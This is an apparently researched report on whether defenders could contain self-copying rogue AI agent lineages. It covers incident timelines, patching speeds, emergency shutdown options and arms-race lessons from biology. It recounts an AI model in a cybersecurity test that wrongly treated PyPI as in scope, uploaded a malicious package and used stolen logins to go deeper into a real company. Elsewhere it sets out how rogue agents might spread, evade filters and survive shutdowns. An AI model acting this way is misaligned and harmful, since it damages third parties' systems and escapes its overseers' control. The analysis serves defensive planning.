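A patch can keep new copies out, but defenders still have to remove the ones already running. The fastest takedown in the 2026 incidents was of a malicious package that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, a public library of Python software, during a cybersecurity test. The model had wrongly identified PyPI as part of the exercise. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after roughly an hour, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

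By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Deleting the package did not revoke that access. Similarly, a hosting company could delete a rogue agent within an hour and still fail to stop it if the agent had already started a copy elsewhere.

PyPI could act alone and without waiting for a person. A company that has to read an abuse report, decide whether it is genuine and contact the customer will probably take more than an hour. Takedowns that cross borders add legal work, such as the court orders that some registries wanted before they would help against Conficker.

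Police uninstalled the Emotet malware 88 days after they announced its international takedown, not counting the time they spent preparing the operation. The delay did limited harm because the criminals could no longer send commands to the infected machines. Self-sufficient AI agents would not need commands, so if defenders cut off the agents' communications but took 88 days to delete them, the agents could keep working the whole time.

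### Three incidents with AI agents

The three 2026 incidents show how long people took to discover what AI agents had done, but three cases are too few to establish a typical time.

| Incident | Began | First known discovery or notification | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 5 days |
| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | The government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
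| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | April | Anthropic found them on 24 July | 85 to 114 days |

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and the company disclosed it within three days. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, and said so publicly the next day. Although Hugging Face responded quickly, it took nine days from the start of the attack to establish whose agents were responsible.

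Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified all three of its incidents by the following day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The long delay came before the review, when nobody was looking for incidents, and it might have lasted much longer without the Hugging Face attack.

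Fortune (2026) reports that none of the three organisations had detected the intrusions. Anthropic's account supports this for the two it had reached by 30 July. Anthropic also says that Claude was not trying to escape from the test and got in using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

Rogue agents would be harder to investigate. Anthropic found its incidents within a day because it had a transcript of everything the agents did, and it could stop the tests immediately. If agents were running on other people's machines, their developer would not have the transcripts and could not shut the agents down directly.

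### From days to generations

The table converts these times into generations. It uses the 54-minute generation from the timed run by Air and colleagues, and an assumed three-day generation for TV boxes.

| What defenders did | Time | Generations at 54 minutes | Generations at three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a package from PyPI | 1 hour | 1 | 0.01 |
| Fix required for the riskiest flaws (US federal deadline) | 3 days | 80 | 1 |
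| Traced the Hugging Face attack after its disclosure | 4 days | 107 | 1.3 |
| Released a patch after attacks began (average) | 7 days | 187 | 2.3 |
| Patched one flaw on one machine (median of closed cases) | 9 days | 240 | 3 |
| Noticed an intrusion (median) | 14 days | 373 | 4.7 |
| Patched a flaw fully across an organisation (median) | 43 days | 1,147 | 14 |
| Learned of the Medicare incident | 84 days | 2,240 | 28 |
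| Uninstalled Emotet after announcing its takedown | 88 days | 2,347 | 29 |
| Noticed an espionage intrusion (median) | 122 days | 3,253 | 41 |
| Fixed half of suppliers' weak passwords and permissions | About 8 months | About 6,500 | About 81 |
| Noticed a BRICKSTORM intrusion (average) | 393 days | 10,480 | 131 |

These counts hold only if the lineage keeps finding machines at the same pace, which a fast lineage probably could not do for long. They also include every generation, whether or not it brings a useful change, so a lineage of exact copies could go through all 10,480 without adapting.

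Even so, they show how different the two lineages are for defenders. In the opening example of a population that regrows between responses, each response removed 90% of the copies. That population shrinks only if responses come less than 3.3 doublings apart, which is ten days if it doubles every three days but only three hours if it doubles every 54 minutes. If each response removed 99%, the limits would be 20 days and six hours.

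Adding the median time to notice an intrusion and the median time to fully patch a flaw gives 57 days, not counting diagnosis or writing the patch. This sum is rough, because medians from different samples don't strictly add and defenders can do some of the work at the same time. But it is so far above both limits that a more careful estimate would probably not change the conclusion. Defenders would need to be several times faster than they usually are now to match the slower lineage, and hundreds of times faster to match the faster one. Only the automatic removal from PyPI comes close to that last speed, and it doesn't show whether automation could speed up the rest of the cycle as much.

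### Emergency options

If ordinary takedowns failed, governments could try to shut down the infrastructure the agents depend on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts the possible measures into three classes by how disruptive they would be.

| Class | Measures against a hostile AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Works only while the problem is small |
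| 1 | Shutting down data centres or parts of the network, with international coordination | Agents may be on machines that authorities cannot reach |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity | Catastrophic harm to people |

Gruetzemacher describes a "swarm" of moderately capable agents spread over cloud servers and household devices, which closely resembles a large rogue lineage. The swarm would be hard to remove because it would have so many copies in so many places. Shutting down data centres would do little against agents on millions of TV boxes, though it might stop those that copy themselves in under an hour.

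According to Gruetzemacher's summary, a 2025 study by Vermeer at RAND, a US research organisation, considered three such options. One is to use specialised AI tools. A "hunter/killer" program would find and delete rogue agents, while "digital vermin" would spread quickly and compete with them for computing resources. Vermeer was unsure that the vermin could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter/killer would probably need to be as unrestricted as the agents it hunted, which would create an obvious new danger.

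Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer thinks a complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult, and Gruetzemacher expects agents to keep spreading during a partial one. The third option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, usually from a nuclear explosion, which would disable electronics over a wide area. Gruetzemacher places its effects in the most extreme class, where the loss of medical care, food and water could affect billions of people.

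A network shutdown has two advantages over a new filter. It stops agents from copying themselves to other machines, so the lineage produces no new generations there while defenders work. It also cuts off agents regardless of any trait except where they run. But agents on machines that still have power could keep rewriting themselves and start spreading again when the connection returns.

Gruetzemacher does not estimate how long any of these measures would take. Some could be automatic, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. He recommends these "circuit-breakers" mainly for accidents in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow. For a hostile AI, he generally prefers measures that officials authorise one step at a time. The most severe would need very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level. This protects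 against a disastrous false alarm, but it is slow. A lineage that doubled every 54 minutes would grow about 100-fold during a six-hour discussion, if it had enough machines.

Gruetzemacher warns that even after defenders stopped the agents, dormant copies could survive on household devices and restart once the restrictions ended, so defenders would have to remove them before reconnecting anything. He thinks replacing the affected network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence that the copies were gone, but considers this unlikely to happen unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival.

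## Can automated defences keep pace?

AI systems can now write a fix for a software flaw faster than Palisade's agents copied themselves. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, the competing systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, compared with 54 minutes for a copy. But a patch protects nobody until people have checked, released and installed it, and those stages take most of the time.

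### A contest in finding and fixing

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the results of a competition in which seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. The systems had to work without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition. Between them they found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of the total, or 80% of those found). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% found and 25% patched.

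The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote 11 patches for such flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists all 11 patches under Java, although six of the 18 flaws were in C programs.

DARPA put the cost at $152 per task, but that counts every success by every team, including finding a flaw or assessing a bug report. The final round cost $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 patches for distinct planted flaws and real ones. This figure is higher partly because several teams solved the same problems, and it is still cheap for a serious flaw. But the contest ended with the patch, so it did not measure how long patches take to install.

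### More flaws than people can fix

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but it gives no total for fixes.

Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws itself, and publishes figures for each stage (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers, the people who look after each program, but 3,225 of those had not been through the outside check. Maintainers had released fixes for 629. Anthropic does not count installations, and notes that a released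 patch may not be widely installed.

The security company VulnCheck puts the number of fixes at only 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 findings are marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic had already listed itself, whereas VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats some 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) provides better evidence for VulnCheck's point by identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

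Other programmes give less detail. OpenAI's Patch the Planet pairs security researchers with open-source projects, and OpenAI reports early results from 19 of the projects. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes Lightwell, which Red Hat and IBM run. Companies use Anthropic's Claude Security to scan their own code.

| Programme | Flaws found | Fixes written | Fixes installed |
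|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 43 | Not part of the contest |
| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws | 18 | 11 | No figure |
| Glasswing partners, first month | Over 10,000 serious ones | No total | No figure |
| Mozilla, testing Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | No figure |
| Anthropic's open-source search, to November 2026 | 6,009 confirmed | 629 released | No figure |
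| Patch the Planet, early results | Hundreds | Dozens accepted by projects | No figure |
| Lightwell, since June 2026 | No separate figure | Over 400 | No figure |
| Claude Security, first three weeks | No figure | Over 2,100 | No separate figure |

The last column matters most against a rogue lineage, because an agent can use a flaw on any machine whose owner has not installed the fix.

### Why the slowest stage sets the pace

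Suppose defenders take ten days to detect a new variant, five to write a fix and 15 to deploy it. Making one stage *k* times faster saves

t × (1 − 1/k)

days, where *t* is the number of days that stage used to take. A tenfold faster fix therefore saves 4.5 of the 30 days, and even an instant fix would save only five.

| What becomes ten times faster | Detect | Fix | Deploy | Total | Generations at 54 minutes |
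|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 days | 5 days | 15 days | 30 days | 800 |
| Fixing | 10 | 0.5 | 15 | 25.5 | 680 |
| Detection | 1 | 5 | 15 | 21 | 560 |
| Deployment | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 16.5 | 440 |
| Detection and deployment | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 200 |
| All three | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 80 |

In the opening example, each response removed 90% of the copies, so defenders had to respond within ten days to shrink a population that doubled every three days. Faster detection and deployment are enough to meet that limit, even if writing fixes gets no faster. For a population that doubled every 54 minutes, the limit was three hours, and even the response time in the last row is 24 times that long.

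When flaws arrive in large numbers, the stage with the least capacity also limits how many get fixed. Between Garrity's count in early September and 2 November, Anthropic's list of possible flaws grew by 11,813, while the number with a released fix rose by 208, from 421 to 629. At that pace, maintainers would need three to four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws still open, although they will probably decide that some don't need fixing. Finding flaws faster would only add to this backlog. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, and Anthropic now plans to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the patched software.

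A flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, shows that AI speeds up some stages of defence more than others. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. Researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol identified an exploitable flaw 12 days after starting an audit on 30 July 2026. The fix took another 71 days, until 21 October, because it required major changes to PHP's core. In that time, a lineage with a 54-minute generation would go through about 1,900 generations. Website owners still had to install the update, and PHP 8.1 and older versions will not get an official fix.

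### Which stages can machines take over?

Automated tools can already do much of the searching for flaws and draft many of the fixes. They speed up the process most when one organisation controls all of it. Companies used Claude Security to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software led to 629 fixes in about seven months. Anthropic attributes the companies' faster pace mainly to their fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* reports that 11 of 23 critical open-source projects on one list have only one or two maintainers.

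Automated patching still involves people. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a person must approve every patch that Claude Security suggests.

Deployment is the hardest stage to speed up where equipment has to keep running. An official at ARPA-H, a US health research agency, told Infosecurity Magazine (*#DEFCON*) that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. A system that writes the patch in 45 minutes barely shortens that delay.

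Defenders can sometimes protect a machine before its owner installs anything. The response plan that OpenAI drew up after the PHP case gives security companies early notice so that they can write firewall rules that block malicious traffic before it reaches the vulnerable program. One company can apply such a rule to many websites at once. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports that OpenAI also imagines a permanent scan of the whole internet that would either alert website owners or patch their systems directly. OpenAI has asked whether governments or operators should use a flaw to patch systems they can no longer log in to, but only if they own those systems or are authorised to manage them, which would exclude a stranger's TV box.

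### What happens when nobody checks

False alarms take time from the people who write fixes. According to VulnCheck, cURL's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had not yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck argues that this undermines Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of checked findings are real. However, that rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and many of the scanner's reports go out without such a review. The cURL results are therefore better evidence that reports need checking than that the 94.2% figure is wrong.

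The models also overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same ones. Claude's ratings would therefore give maintainers little help in deciding what to fix first.

False alarms do more harm when a machine acts on them without human review. Suppose a hosting company has a million accounts, and rogue agents run on 100 of them. A detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the legitimate accounts. If the company automatically closed every flagged account, it would shut out about 1,000 legitimate customers to stop 90 agents. If 20 staff checked the flagged accounts first, at ten minutes each, they would need about nine hours, enough time for a lineage that doubled every 54 minutes to grow about 1,000-fold. The company could instead suspend the accounts at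 once and have staff check them afterwards. Wrongly flagged customers would then lose service for up to nine hours, but the suspended agents could not spread during the checks.

Companies cannot easily undo a broken update. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. The incident also shows that automatic deployment can reach millions of machines in little more than an hour. Sending an update to 1% of machines first would limit the damage from a faulty update, but the other 99% would stay exposed to attack while the company waited for the result.

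An attacker can tolerate far more errors than a defender. The Qwen agent could still spread even though it left a working copy in only a third of its attempts, but nobody would install patches that broke two out of three machines.

### The attackers' side

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports its February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Its November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. At the faster rate, the length grows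 by about 40% in the 71 days that PHP's maintainers and their partners took to release a fix.

Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend. AISI's test set has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set is too easy to measure the model's limits. AISI also caps how much text a model can process per task, so its results understate what a model could do with a higher cap.

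AISI also has two simulated corporate networks for testing longer attacks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts and on the other in 3 of 10. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI gave the models their initial access. The results show rapid growth in skill, but not how well that skill works against a company that defends itself. Defenders also benefit from this skill, because a model that can exploit a flaw can help them decide which flaws to fix first.

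### More computing power and a head start

Defenders can afford much more computation than a lineage running on household devices. The Kimwolf-sized fleet in Anthropic's study had the computing power of about 40 H100 chips. Renting that many for a year costs about $700,000, at an assumed $2 an hour each. In August 2026, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, 50 times as much. The advantage is smaller against a lineage that controls 10,000 GPU machines, because renting that many at $1.50 an hour each would use up $35 million in about 97 days. Credits also only speed up work that a model can do, and a hospital would still have to wait for a quiet period to install updates.

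Early access favours defenders too. Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview from April, while Anthropic's other business customers could first scan their code with its successor, Mythos 5, on 21 August. Those customers received findings and suggested patches but could not use the model directly, a restriction that makes misuse harder. Smaller organisations that are not Anthropic customers depend on security products built on the model, or on their software suppliers.

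It is unclear how large a head start this gives defenders. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic has not released enough detail to support its claims. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Wiz independently found both critical PHP flaws, so capable attackers might have found them too. A rogue lineage running open-weight models would probably start some way behind, but most of the flaws Anthropic has reported could still be unpatched when those models catch up.

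So far, attackers have made little use of these discoveries. VulnCheck has linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks using only two, or 0.45%. That is close to Qualys's 0.74% for all flaws disclosed in 2025, although the two companies count differently. Defenders may not need to clear the whole backlog if they can tell which few flaws attackers are likely to use. But attackers have had little time to use recently published flaws, and the small number of past attacks is weak evidence of what agents could do if they can try many flaws with little effort.

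### One unpatched machine

A rogue lineage can survive on one machine, but it needs a steady supply of new ones to grow. A thief who wants one company's data needs only one, so defenders must protect every machine against that kind of attack. In the earlier patching example, a rogue agent that tried machines at random could no longer sustain its numbers once fewer than a fifth of them were unpatched, so defenders did not have to patch every machine.

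Patching can stop a rogue AI lineage only if failed attempts to break into patched machines use up the agent's limited time. If the agent could check machines quickly and concentrate on the vulnerable ones, it might still leave several copies of itself, though finding each host would take longer. Patching would then only slow the lineage.

Devices that never receive updates are the strongest reason to doubt that automated defences can keep pace, because better models and faster patches don't help if nobody can install the fix. Lightwell addresses part of this problem by adapting fixes to older software that companies still use, but its most advanced service is for selected business customers. The owner of a $55 TV box has no comparable service, so protection may depend on an internet provider blocking the device's traffic or on someone unplugging it.

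## Which side gains when both keep adapting?

When defenders improve, a rogue lineage that can vary will change in response, and defenders then have to change again. Biologists have studied this kind of contest since 1973, when Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis. He had compiled survival times for tens of thousands of fossil genera (groups of closely related species) and found that a group's chance of extinction did not seem to depend on its age. If species simply became better suited to their surroundings, older groups should have been safer. Van Valen suggested that a species' enemies and competitors keep adapting too, so it has to keep changing just to hold its position. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must keep running to stay in the same place.

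A contest in which both sides keep adapting can escalate or cycle. In escalation, both sides keep improving. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* describes this in the early stages of laboratory contests between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. More resistant bacteria and more infectious phages repeatedly take over. In cycling, neither side improves overall. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, which gives rare types an advantage. A rare type then becomes common, and the parasites adapt to it in turn.

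Biologists can tell escalation from cycling by exposing hosts to parasites from the past, present and future. If the contest is escalating, later parasites should infect more hosts, as Buckling and Rainey found in 2002 with *P. fluorescens* and its phage. If it is cycling, later parasites may do worse because they have adapted to different hosts.

### Parasites from a pond's past

In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) ran this test on a natural population. The mud of a Belgian pond had preserved dormant eggs of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and spores of *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that stops infected fleas from reproducing. Each two-centimetre layer had built up over two to four years. The team hatched fleas from different layers and exposed them to bacteria from the same layer, the layer below and the layer above.

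Bacteria from the same layer infected 65% of the fleas on average, compared with 55% for older bacteria and 57% for newer ones. The newer bacteria had apparently lost some of their ability to infect the older fleas, as expected under cycling. The evidence is not strong, though, because the overall effect was on the border of statistical significance and was absent from one of the two experiments, which used only one sample of bacteria per layer.

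The bacteria became more harmful but not more infectious over the 17 to 28 years that the mud covered. Newer bacteria produced more spores and reduced the fleas' reproduction more. Likewise, defenders who tracked only how many rogue agents got past a filter could miss an increase in the damage each one did.

The time between samples also matters. In the team's simulations, averaging over 11 generations reproduced the pattern found in the pond, while averaging over 21 hid the cycles. A monthly comparison would average over about 800 generations of a lineage with a 54-minute generation time.

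Defenders could run a similar test by keeping old filters and captured agents. If new agents got past every old filter, the contest would be escalating. If new agents failed against some filters that their ancestors had evaded, defenders could bring those filters back.

Escalation seems more likely than Red Queen cycles. Auld, Hall and Duffy (2012) note in *Epidemiology of a Daphnia-Multiparasite System and Its Implications for the Red Queen* that these cycles require infection to depend on the exact combination of host and parasite types. Parasites that adapt to new hosts also often lose some ability to infect old ones. Agents that keep notes on old filters would not face this trade-off.

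### Faster evolution is not the same as winning

Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010) tested whether a coevolving opponent speeds up evolution, again using *P. fluorescens* and its phage. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes the two treatments. In one, the researchers repeatedly gave the virus fresh bacteria from frozen stocks of the original strain, so only the virus could evolve. In the other, they moved 1% of the whole culture to a new flask every 48 hours, so both could evolve. The virus's genes changed significantly faster when the bacteria could evolve too. According to *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, the genes involved in infection changed fastest.

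Another phage, Qβ, gave a similar result over 54 daily transfers with *E. coli*. *Ongoing phenotypic and genomic changes in experimental coevolution of RNA bacteriophage Qβ* reports that the phage accumulated mutations 3.4 times as fast when the bacteria could evolve too as when researchers gave it fresh bacteria every day.

Defenders who keep updating their filters may therefore make a rogue lineage evolve faster, but this is no reason to stop. A virus that faces the same bacteria every day evolves more slowly because it has fewer new defenses to overcome, yet the bacteria are no safer. The rate of change in a lineage's prompts or code would likewise be a poor measure of whether it was beating the defenders.

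### The rabbit and the fox

Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, proposed a reason why one side might stay ahead, which they called the life-dinner principle. It has four steps:

1. A rabbit that loses a race against a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal.
2. A mutation that makes foxes lose races can therefore persist longer among foxes than a mutation that makes rabbits lose can among rabbits. (Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle* quotes this part of the argument.)
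3. Selection for winning is therefore stronger on rabbits.
4. The side under stronger selection may adapt faster, so rabbits should tend to be ahead.

In 1982, Dawkins himself described an exception, the rare-enemy principle. If foxes are rare, most rabbits never meet one, so being slow does them little harm, but a fox has to catch rabbits throughout its life.

*Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) combines both principles in one model. The model measures selection by how much longer an animal lives if it does slightly better than others of its species in each encounter. The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented case in which each predator attacks once a month and half its attacks succeed. Without predation or hunger, an animal of either species would live for a month on average. Hunger raises the predators' death rate by a fifth.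 The figures show the gain in lifespan from winning one more encounter in every hundred.

| Prey per predator | Gain for a prey animal | Gain for a predator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.67% | 0.33% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.33% |

When predators and prey are equal in number, selection is twice as strong on the prey, as the life-dinner principle predicts. The advantage reverses once there are more than 2.5 prey per predator, which is common in nature. McLean and colleagues conclude that other differences between the species easily override the life-dinner principle.

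The fourth step also has problems, because stronger selection need not produce a stronger response. The response also depends on heritable variation, and Brodie and Brodie argued in 1999 that strong selection on prey may use this up. Peter Abrams argued in 1986 that an improvement on one side need not lead to a matching one on the other. For instance, better defences may leave more prey alive, so predators meet prey more often and can do just as well despite a lower success rate.

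### When the rogue agent is the rabbit

A rogue agent is in the rabbit's position. If it fails to get past defenders, they delete it, whereas a defender who fails usually loses money or data. The rare-enemy principle, which usually works against prey, would also favour a small rogue lineage. Each agent meets defences whenever it tries to copy itself, but most organisations might never meet a rogue agent. This resembles the first row of the table, where predators outnumber prey and selection on prey is five times as strong. As the lineage grew, more organisations would meet it, and this part of its advantage would shrink. But even strong selection cannot change a lineage of exact copies.

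Defenders also differ from foxes because they do not have to wait for selection. A hosting company can fix a weakness after reading about an attack on a competitor, or before anyone has attacked. If defences improved only because badly defended companies went bankrupt, improvement would take years. But capable agents could also plan ahead by testing changes before relying on them.

If rogue agents threatened people's lives, the defenders' survival would be at stake too. Selection would still help defenders little, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no better-adapted survivors. Higher stakes could improve defence only by persuading people to act beforehand.

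Whether defenders act depends on who would bear the loss. Suppose a hosting company faces a 1% chance each year that agents on its servers cause $100 million of damage, but it would have to pay only $1 million of that. Preventing the damage is worth $1 million a year to society and $10,000 a year to the company. If the possible damage rose to $100 billion and the company still had to pay only $1 million, it would have no more financial reason to act. Liability laws or public funding could change this.

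Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar problem in a model where people can choose which AI systems to support. Telling helpful systems from harmful ones takes effort, but everyone benefits. If everyone benefits equally, natural selection favours people who leave the effort to others. Even if those who make the effort gain something extra, the practice survives only when enough people already take part. Real people can agree to share the work, but selection in the model doesn't produce such agreements.

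### Why haven't fast parasites wiped out slow hosts?

The side that reproduces faster does not always win. Bacteria that divide one to ten times a day go through roughly 9,000 to 90,000 generations in a human generation of about 25 years, yet they have not wiped out humans.

McLean and colleagues note that theoretical work on parasites and their hosts finds that faster evolution always gives an advantage, whereas in partnerships that benefit both sides, a slowly evolving species can sometimes gain more. The advantage of faster evolution can still be too small to decide the outcome. In their own simulations, either predators or prey could end up ahead, and the winner was not necessarily the species with shorter generations.

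Early laboratory contests between *E. coli* and its phages show how the faster side can lose. Phages can release many offspring from one infected cell, but *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that these contests seemed to last only half a cycle to one and a half cycles, where a cycle is new bacterial resistance followed by a phage that overcomes it. They stopped when the bacteria evolved resistance that the phage could not overcome, usually by changing the surface structure the phage attached to. Lenski and Levin argued that bacteria had more ways to make such changes than the phage had to respond.

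Defenders can do something similar by switching off an exploited service instead of repairing it. This would stop agents that had no other way in, however quickly they copied themselves. Agents that can use several kinds of weakness, as Palisade's did, would be much harder to stop.

Population size matters as well as speed. The Molecular Ecologist's *Genomic data reveal links between demography and adaptation in experimental host-virus coevolution* (2019) points out that parasites usually have shorter generations and larger populations than their hosts, but if the hosts become resistant, the parasite population collapses and produces fewer useful mutations. *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations* (Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison, 2016) describes an experiment in which phages were more likely to die out when resources were scarce, partly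 because of highly resistant bacteria.

This applies well to rogue AI. In the earlier example, a useful variant took 27 minutes on average to appear among 10,000 agents. With only 100 agents, it would take an average of 45 hours. Defenders who keep the population small therefore slow its adaptation even if they cannot slow its copying.

However, the hosts alive today are the ones that parasites did not wipe out, so their survival makes the slow side's chances look better than they were.

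### Do defenders have what protects slow hosts?

The human immune system can improve its antibodies in days or weeks, while the person's inherited genes stay the same. It does this through selection among fast-breeding white blood cells called B cells. Different B cells make different antibodies. The cells whose antibodies fit an invader multiply and mutate, and those with the best fit multiply further.

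The closest counterpart to the immune system is a detection system that learns from each captured agent and updates itself. A company could copy a new detection rule to every customer, whereas a person who recovers from an infection cannot copy the resulting B cells to everyone else. However, immune cells act throughout the body without waiting for approval, while most organisations still take weeks to detect intruders and install patches, and many cheap household devices have no comparable defence. Giving automated defences the freedom to act without approval would also risk damage to the systems they protect, just as immune systems sometimes attack the body.

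Genetic diversity protects hosts because a parasite that easily infects one host genotype may fail against another. *The timings of host diapause and epidemic progression mediate host genetic diversity* describes 12 *Daphnia* genotypes from one site in Scotland. After the same exposure to the parasite *Pasteuria*, the average share infected ranged from none to 75% across genotypes.

Using different software on different machines could limit a rogue lineage in the same way. Suppose an agent leaves five copies on average when it can break into the software on every machine. If defenders divide the machines equally among six unrelated systems and the agent can break into only one of them, its net reproduction number, R, falls to 0.83 and the lineage shrinks. If the agent can break into two, R is 1.67 and the lineage grows. Diversity therefore works best against agents that can break into few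 kinds of system, and better models will probably be able to break into more. Defenders would also have to maintain six systems instead of one.

A lack of diversity can hurt the lineage too. Lo and Zhao point out that AI instances with the same weights and infrastructure can fail together.

Sex protects hosts by producing new combinations of genes, so parasites that have adapted to the parents may be less suited to their offspring. In 2011, Levi Morran and colleagues tested this with roundworms and a bacterium that infects them. When the bacterium could coevolve with its hosts, it quickly wiped out populations that reproduced only by self-fertilisation, while populations that mated survived. In populations that could do either, mating became more common.

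Defenders can also vary their defences. If each company runs three of ten independent checks, chosen at random and changed often, there are 120 possible combinations. An agent that can evade exactly three of the ten has a 1 in 120 chance of getting past a given company. One that can evade seven has a 29% chance, and one that can evade all ten gets past every company. Shuffling the checks therefore delays agents only while they can evade some but not all of them. If agents share what they learn, they can also combine improvements, which the self-fertilising roundworms could not do.

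Hosts also have some protection because parasites depend on them. As hosts become rare, a parasite that can't infect other species finds fewer to infect. It can still become more harmful, as the parasite of the Belgian water fleas did. In Lo and Zhao's model, AIs that need people to restore them after failures cannot drive the human population to zero, because they decline along with it. A rogue lineage could similarly depend on people for electricity and replacement hardware. In the model, this protection can disappear once AIs can restore themselves.
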